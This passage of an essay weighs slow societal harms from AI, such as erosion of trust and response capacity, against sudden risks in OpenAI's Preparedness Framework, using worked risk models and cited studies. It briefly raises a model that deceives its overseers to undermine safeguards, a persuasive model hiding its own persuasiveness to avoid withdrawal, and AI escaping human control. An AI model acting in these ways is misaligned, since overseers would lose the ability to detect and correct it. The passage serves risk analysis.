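The best reason to rank harms by irreversibility is that people can learn from reversible harms and correct them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentator applies similar reasoning to sudden harms. The commentator argues that small-scale misuse of a model will probably come before large-scale misuse, and that a company running the model on its own servers can withdraw it. The commentator therefore considers even biological and cyber misuse of such models relatively low-stakes, and thinks OpenAI was right to stop tracking persuasion.

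People can reverse a slow harm only if they notice it, agree that it is a harm and act, and erosion weakens these abilities. Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis includes this loss of self-correction. Mowshowitz says that a sufficiently persuasive model could convince people that it was not persuasive, and then nobody would think to withdraw it.

Suppose, in a simple model, that AI does 3 points of damage a year on a 100-point scale of response capacity, and society repairs a tenth of the existing damage each year. The damage levels off at 30 points, because a tenth of 30 is 3. Now suppose that damage also slows repair, so that a society that has lost half its capacity repairs at half the speed. Society can then repair at most 2.5 points a year, so the damage keeps growing. At 2 points of damage a year, it would still level off, at about 28 points. A harm that is tolerable at one pace could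 therefore become irremediable at a slightly faster one. It would then meet OpenAI's criterion, but only if an assessor had foreseen that it would become irremediable.

Nobody has shown that AI damage behaves like this, and some repairs don't depend on what has eroded. A government can hire more judges to clear a backlog even if few people trust the news. Losing trust and shared facts is more worrying, because voters have to agree that there is a problem before a government can spend much on it.

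The objection has another weakness even if self-correction works. As the pandemic example showed, erosion that people completely repair after five years still adds half as much existential risk as erosion that lasts ten. Reversibility therefore limits a slow harm's contribution to that risk but doesn't remove it.

### Where to draw the line

Ord worried that too many things would count as risk or security factors, and a developer's list of risk factors could grow to include every complaint about AI. Expert ratings of severity would not keep the list short. Saeri and colleagues report that all 24 risks in their study still had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2030, even if governments and companies took practical measures. The chance was 12 per cent for environmental harm, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks, and 11 per cent for inequality and unemployment.

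A better cut-off would use the ranking rule, which multiplies a factor's chance of occurring by its multiplier minus one. A developer could list only factors whose result exceeds the share of total risk from the smallest domain it already tests for. In the worked example, that domain is cyberattacks, at 4.3 per cent, so a factor with a 30 per cent chance of occurring would need a multiplier of about 1.15.

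Anyone proposing a factor should also have to name the shock and the part of the response that the factor would weaken, and count only the damage due to AI. Suppose a loss of trust has a multiplier of 1.2, but half of the loss would have happened without AI. The part due to AI has a multiplier of about 1.1, so the factor no longer qualifies for the list.

The evidence is currently so thin that the result depends on whether someone chooses 1.1 or 1.2. The cut-off would still be useful because it would exclude factors for which nobody can name a shock and would make people state assumptions that others could check.

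### When the net effect is unknown

OpenAI already tracks biological and cyber capabilities, although it notes that the first can lead to discoveries and cures and the second can help protect vulnerable systems. Tracking them still makes sense, since safeguards can block some harmful uses and leave most of the benefits. By the same standard, a developer would not exclude AI's effect on a society's response just because AI can strengthen that response as well as weaken it.

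The same may be true of persuasion. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but remained almost as good at refuting them. A developer can therefore influence whether the net effect is good or bad.

Uncertainty about whether a model raises or lowers risk can also make research more valuable. Suppose a new model is equally likely to multiply the chance of a failed response by 1.4 or by 0.8. The average is 1.1, which looks like a minor problem. If the developer could find out which was true and, in the bad case, fix the model so that it had no effect, the average would fall to 0.9 and the model would be a security factor.

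The objection is stronger when the harm and the benefit come from the same feature. A system that finds growths for doctors may, by doing so, weaken their own ability to find them. No filter can remove the harm and keep the benefit, so researchers have to weigh one against the other, taking into account how often the system is likely to fail when people need it.

### Concern and testing

OpenAI says its five criteria identify capabilities that are "a priority for us to prepare in advance". Preparing for a harm is much easier when testers can measure it before release. OpenAI's biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the initial idea through acquiring, growing and preparing the material to releasing it. Specialists write questions on tasks such as troubleshooting laboratory work, and the company can follow up with more expensive studies in real laboratories. No comparable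 test can measure how ten years of using a model will affect a country's hospitals.

Li and colleagues argue against discounting slow harms for being harder to measure. They say that safety assessments concentrate on vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. A dangerous answer is easy to reproduce and assign to a team, so it fits into a company's routine in a way that a gradual change does not. They call the resulting underestimate of slow harms "trajectory neglect", though they do not claim that slow harms are worse than existential threats.

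The proposed studies would test whole histories of use. Testers would vary how often a request is repeated, the order in which a user reveals personal details, the gaps between sessions and whether the model remembers earlier ones. Simulated users could help find risky patterns, but only studies of real people could show effects on judgement or trust. Developers would then publish which settings and populations they had tested and for how long.

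Such research is expensive and could delay useful products. Li and colleagues answer that developers should match the evidence to the product, so a tool for a single task would need much less evidence than a personal adviser that people consult for years. They also warn that looking for harmful patterns requires access to sensitive conversations, which could turn a safety measure into surveillance.

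Even with these studies, the objection is largely right about testing models. Suppose that in the worked example a good biology test would let developers halve the risk from pandemics, while a manipulation test would let them prevent a twentieth of erosion's contribution. The biology test would remove 0.0115 percentage points of risk and the manipulation test about 0.0017. Biology tests should then come first, although erosion contributes 50% more to total risk than pandemics do.

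Erosion may deserve more money than can usefully be spent on model tests. The rest could go to field studies, crisis exercises or keeping people's skills in practice. If developers fund only what they can already measure, nobody will develop better measures. OpenAI's work on its Research Categories partly addresses this problem.

### Who should respond

OpenAI says many of the problems with persuasion need systemic or societal solutions. The same is true of biological weapons. Stopping a pandemic takes vaccines, laboratories and public cooperation, none of which an AI company supplies, yet OpenAI still tests whether its models could help start one.

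Mowshowitz agrees that society has to do much of the work on persuasion, but thinks this does not excuse OpenAI. He argues that no society could cope with a model at the old Critical level for persuasion, even if it prepared in advance. He also thinks developers should start tracking a risk long before it becomes a problem, since a developer that drops a risk until it looks dangerous may act too late.

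The commentator who supported dropping persuasion still worries somewhat about models that manipulate or deceive, but less about models that change people's views, the aspect of persuasion OpenAI had focused on. The disagreement with Mowshowitz is therefore partly about which ability to test. A model that deceives its overseers could directly undermine OpenAI's safeguards, a risk the company already lists as a Research Category.

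Developers and governments could divide the work according to what each can observe. A developer can see how people use its models and can change the default settings, but it cannot see whether a region's residents still trust their health department, which a government can measure with surveys. Kasirzadeh warns of a "risk fragmentation problem", in which separate approaches to AI risk leave gaps where harms build up unnoticed. Such a gap could form here, because a developer may leave slow harms to governments while governments wait for evidence that only developers have.

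### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other harms?

Attention is limited, and people have used this to argue against both sides. *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. A developer might instead worry that adding slow harms to its list would distract from biological weapons.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a worry like that of the *Nature* editors, that talk of existential risk draws attention away from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people. The first used 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants read five news headlines with short introductions, all about either AI's existential risks, its immediate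 harms or its benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in tone. A control group read no headlines.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table gives the effect of reading about existential risks, and a dash marks a result that the paper does not report:

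| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 (not significant) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 (borderline) | +0.11 (not significant) |

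The significance levels reported here are corrected for the 69 hypotheses that Hoes and Gilardi tested. The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. The only sign of distraction was a fall in the perceived impact of immediate harms in the second experiment, which just missed significance and did not recur in the larger third experiment. Across all groups in the third experiment, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

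In a University of Zurich announcement, Gilardi concluded that public discussion should not be "either-or". The evidence supports this for the public, but the experiments measured only what people felt after reading a few headlines once. A safety team with a fixed budget can't test more for every risk the way a survey respondent can report more worry about every risk.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to keep people mobilised because people avoid thinking about death, misjudge exponential growth and see no connection to their own lives. Public concern rises more when messages describe lost jobs, damaged relationships or poor mental health. If so, work on slow harms could win support for rules that also reduce sudden risks. But concern about losing a job may not carry over to support for testing whether a model can design a virus.

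The arguments for giving slow harms more weight do not settle how a developer should divide its budget. OpenAI set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and a long list of slow harms could draw attention away from them. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because studies of manipulation would not take up virologists' time. The two kinds of work would still compete for money and for time before a release.

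### If AI advances very fast

Slow harms take time to build up, so if AI systems became powerful enough to escape human control within a few years, most of the erosion that people worry about would not have happened yet. Suppose the multiplier rises steadily from 1 to 1.5 over ten years. If shocks are equally likely throughout, the multiplier averages 1.25. If all the danger falls in the first three years, it reaches only 1.15 and averages 1.075, so erosion raises the risk by 7.5 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

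But those would also be the years when society most needed its capacity to respond. If the total risk from shocks were more than about three times as high in the fast case, erosion would add at least as much risk as in the slow one. Someone who expects AI to advance that quickly may well expect such an increase, so fast progress alone does not show that erosion is unimportant. The multiplier's ceiling still applies, so erosion matters less if a fast-moving AI system would defeat even a healthy society.

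Fast AI progress changes what is worth doing. A society with unpractised engineers and an understaffed health agency is equally vulnerable whether AI or budget cuts caused the weakness. If there are only three years to prepare, strengthening society's ability to respond would probably do more good than preventing erosion of that ability that AI might cause later.

A proposal from OpenAI gives another reason why human capacity matters. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called for limits on how smart AI systems can get relative to people, and wrote that these limits could rise partly "as human capabilities grow". According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI is ready to give up superintelligence if humanity cannot control it*, the company suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the nearest thing to an IQ score for AI. Governments or companies that adopted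 such limits would need a measure for people as well. Loss of human skill, whatever its cause, would then be a reason to slow AI development.

### Three remedies

Developers could correct the undercounting by listing risk factors separately or by adding an indirect score to every domain. Governments could also measure response capacity directly, without testing models. The remedies would have different effects on how manipulation ranks against biological weapons:

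| Remedy | Manipulation against biological weapons | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Separate list of risk factors | No comparison, since each ranks only within its own list | Developers may neglect the second list |
| Indirect score for every domain | Manipulation ranks higher only if it also weakens the response to other shocks | Nobody has measured the multipliers |
| Direct measurement of response capacity | No ranking, but poor results could make both more urgent | Results don't show a developer what to change in a model |

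A separate list would be the easiest change to adopt. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* already puts systemic risks, which arise from widespread use of AI across society, in a category beside misuse and malfunctions, though it notes that a risk can belong to more than one. OpenAI's Research Categories are a closer model. They cover capabilities that undermine the company's own safeguards, and OpenAI could extend them to capabilities that undermine public safeguards, such as quarantine. Manipulation would then qualify without meeting the irreversibility criterion.

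The list would also avoid adding up contributions that overlap. But it would give a developer no guidance on how to divide its budget between the two lists, and OpenAI's obligations for its Research Categories are already weak. To have much effect, a new list would need its own funding and a deadline for the developer to either set a threshold for each factor or explain why it could not.

An indirect score, which counts a risk's effect on other risks, is the only remedy that would rank manipulation and biological weapons on one scale. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a broader ranking than OpenAI's. It rates situations by urgency, which depends on harms already occurring, how fast they spread and how much time remains to intervene. It also rates their potential consequences by reach, duration and reversibility. Manipulation could score high on urgency, since influence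 campaigns are already happening and are cheap to copy, while biological weapons would score higher on consequences. Counting duration also raises the ranking of slow harms, but none of these measures includes a risk's effect on other risks.

The worked example shows how an indirect score would change the order. Treat its pandemic as an engineered one, and give erosion a 30 per cent chance and a multiplier of 1.5:

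| Assumption about manipulation | Contribution of manipulation (percentage points) | Contribution of biological weapons (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Causes all the erosion and weakens the response to every shock | 0.0345 | 0.023 |
| Causes a third of the erosion and weakens the response to every shock | 0.0115 | 0.023 |
| Causes all the erosion but weakens only the response to pandemics | 0.003 | 0.023 |

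If manipulation adds to existential risk only by worsening pandemics, and all those pandemics come from biological weapons, then it cannot rank above biological weapons, however much it worsens them. Preventing the pandemics would remove all of manipulation's contribution along with the rest of the pandemic risk. The best available evidence, that distrust worsens pandemics, is therefore not enough to rank manipulation above biological weapons. The order depends on whether manipulation also weakens the response to a loss of control over AI, and there is hardly any evidence that it does.

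Existing expert ratings cannot provide an indirect score. Saeri and colleagues' participants gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If these 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent. Saeri and colleagues warn against this inference because they did not assess the joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. Some of the ratings may refer to the same catastrophe, so adding indirect effects to them could count it again.

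If governments measured response capacity directly, they would not need to show that AI had damaged it or work out whether AI's net effect is good or bad. They could time how long officials take to identify a simulated outbreak, test whether hospital staff can work without AI, and survey the public on whether they would follow quarantine. If exercises showed that the response to a pandemic fails 20 per cent of the time instead of 10, the risk from biological weapons in the worked example would double, which would strengthen the case for testing models for biological capabilities. Addressing manipulation would also become more urgent, but only if the failures came from distrust rather than, for instance, a shortage of laboratory staff.

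Such measurement would suit the network of sector monitors that Kasirzadeh proposes. She would combine the network with central oversight of the most advanced AI development, somewhat as international inspectors monitor nuclear material. The sector monitors could detect a fall in response capacity, but they would need data on AI use from developers to learn why it was happening.

OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so it could add a separate list now. The indirect score should not be used until exercises and surveys have produced multipliers that people with different views of AI would accept. Until then, a developer could keep manipulation low in its ranking by choosing a low multiplier, such as 1.1.
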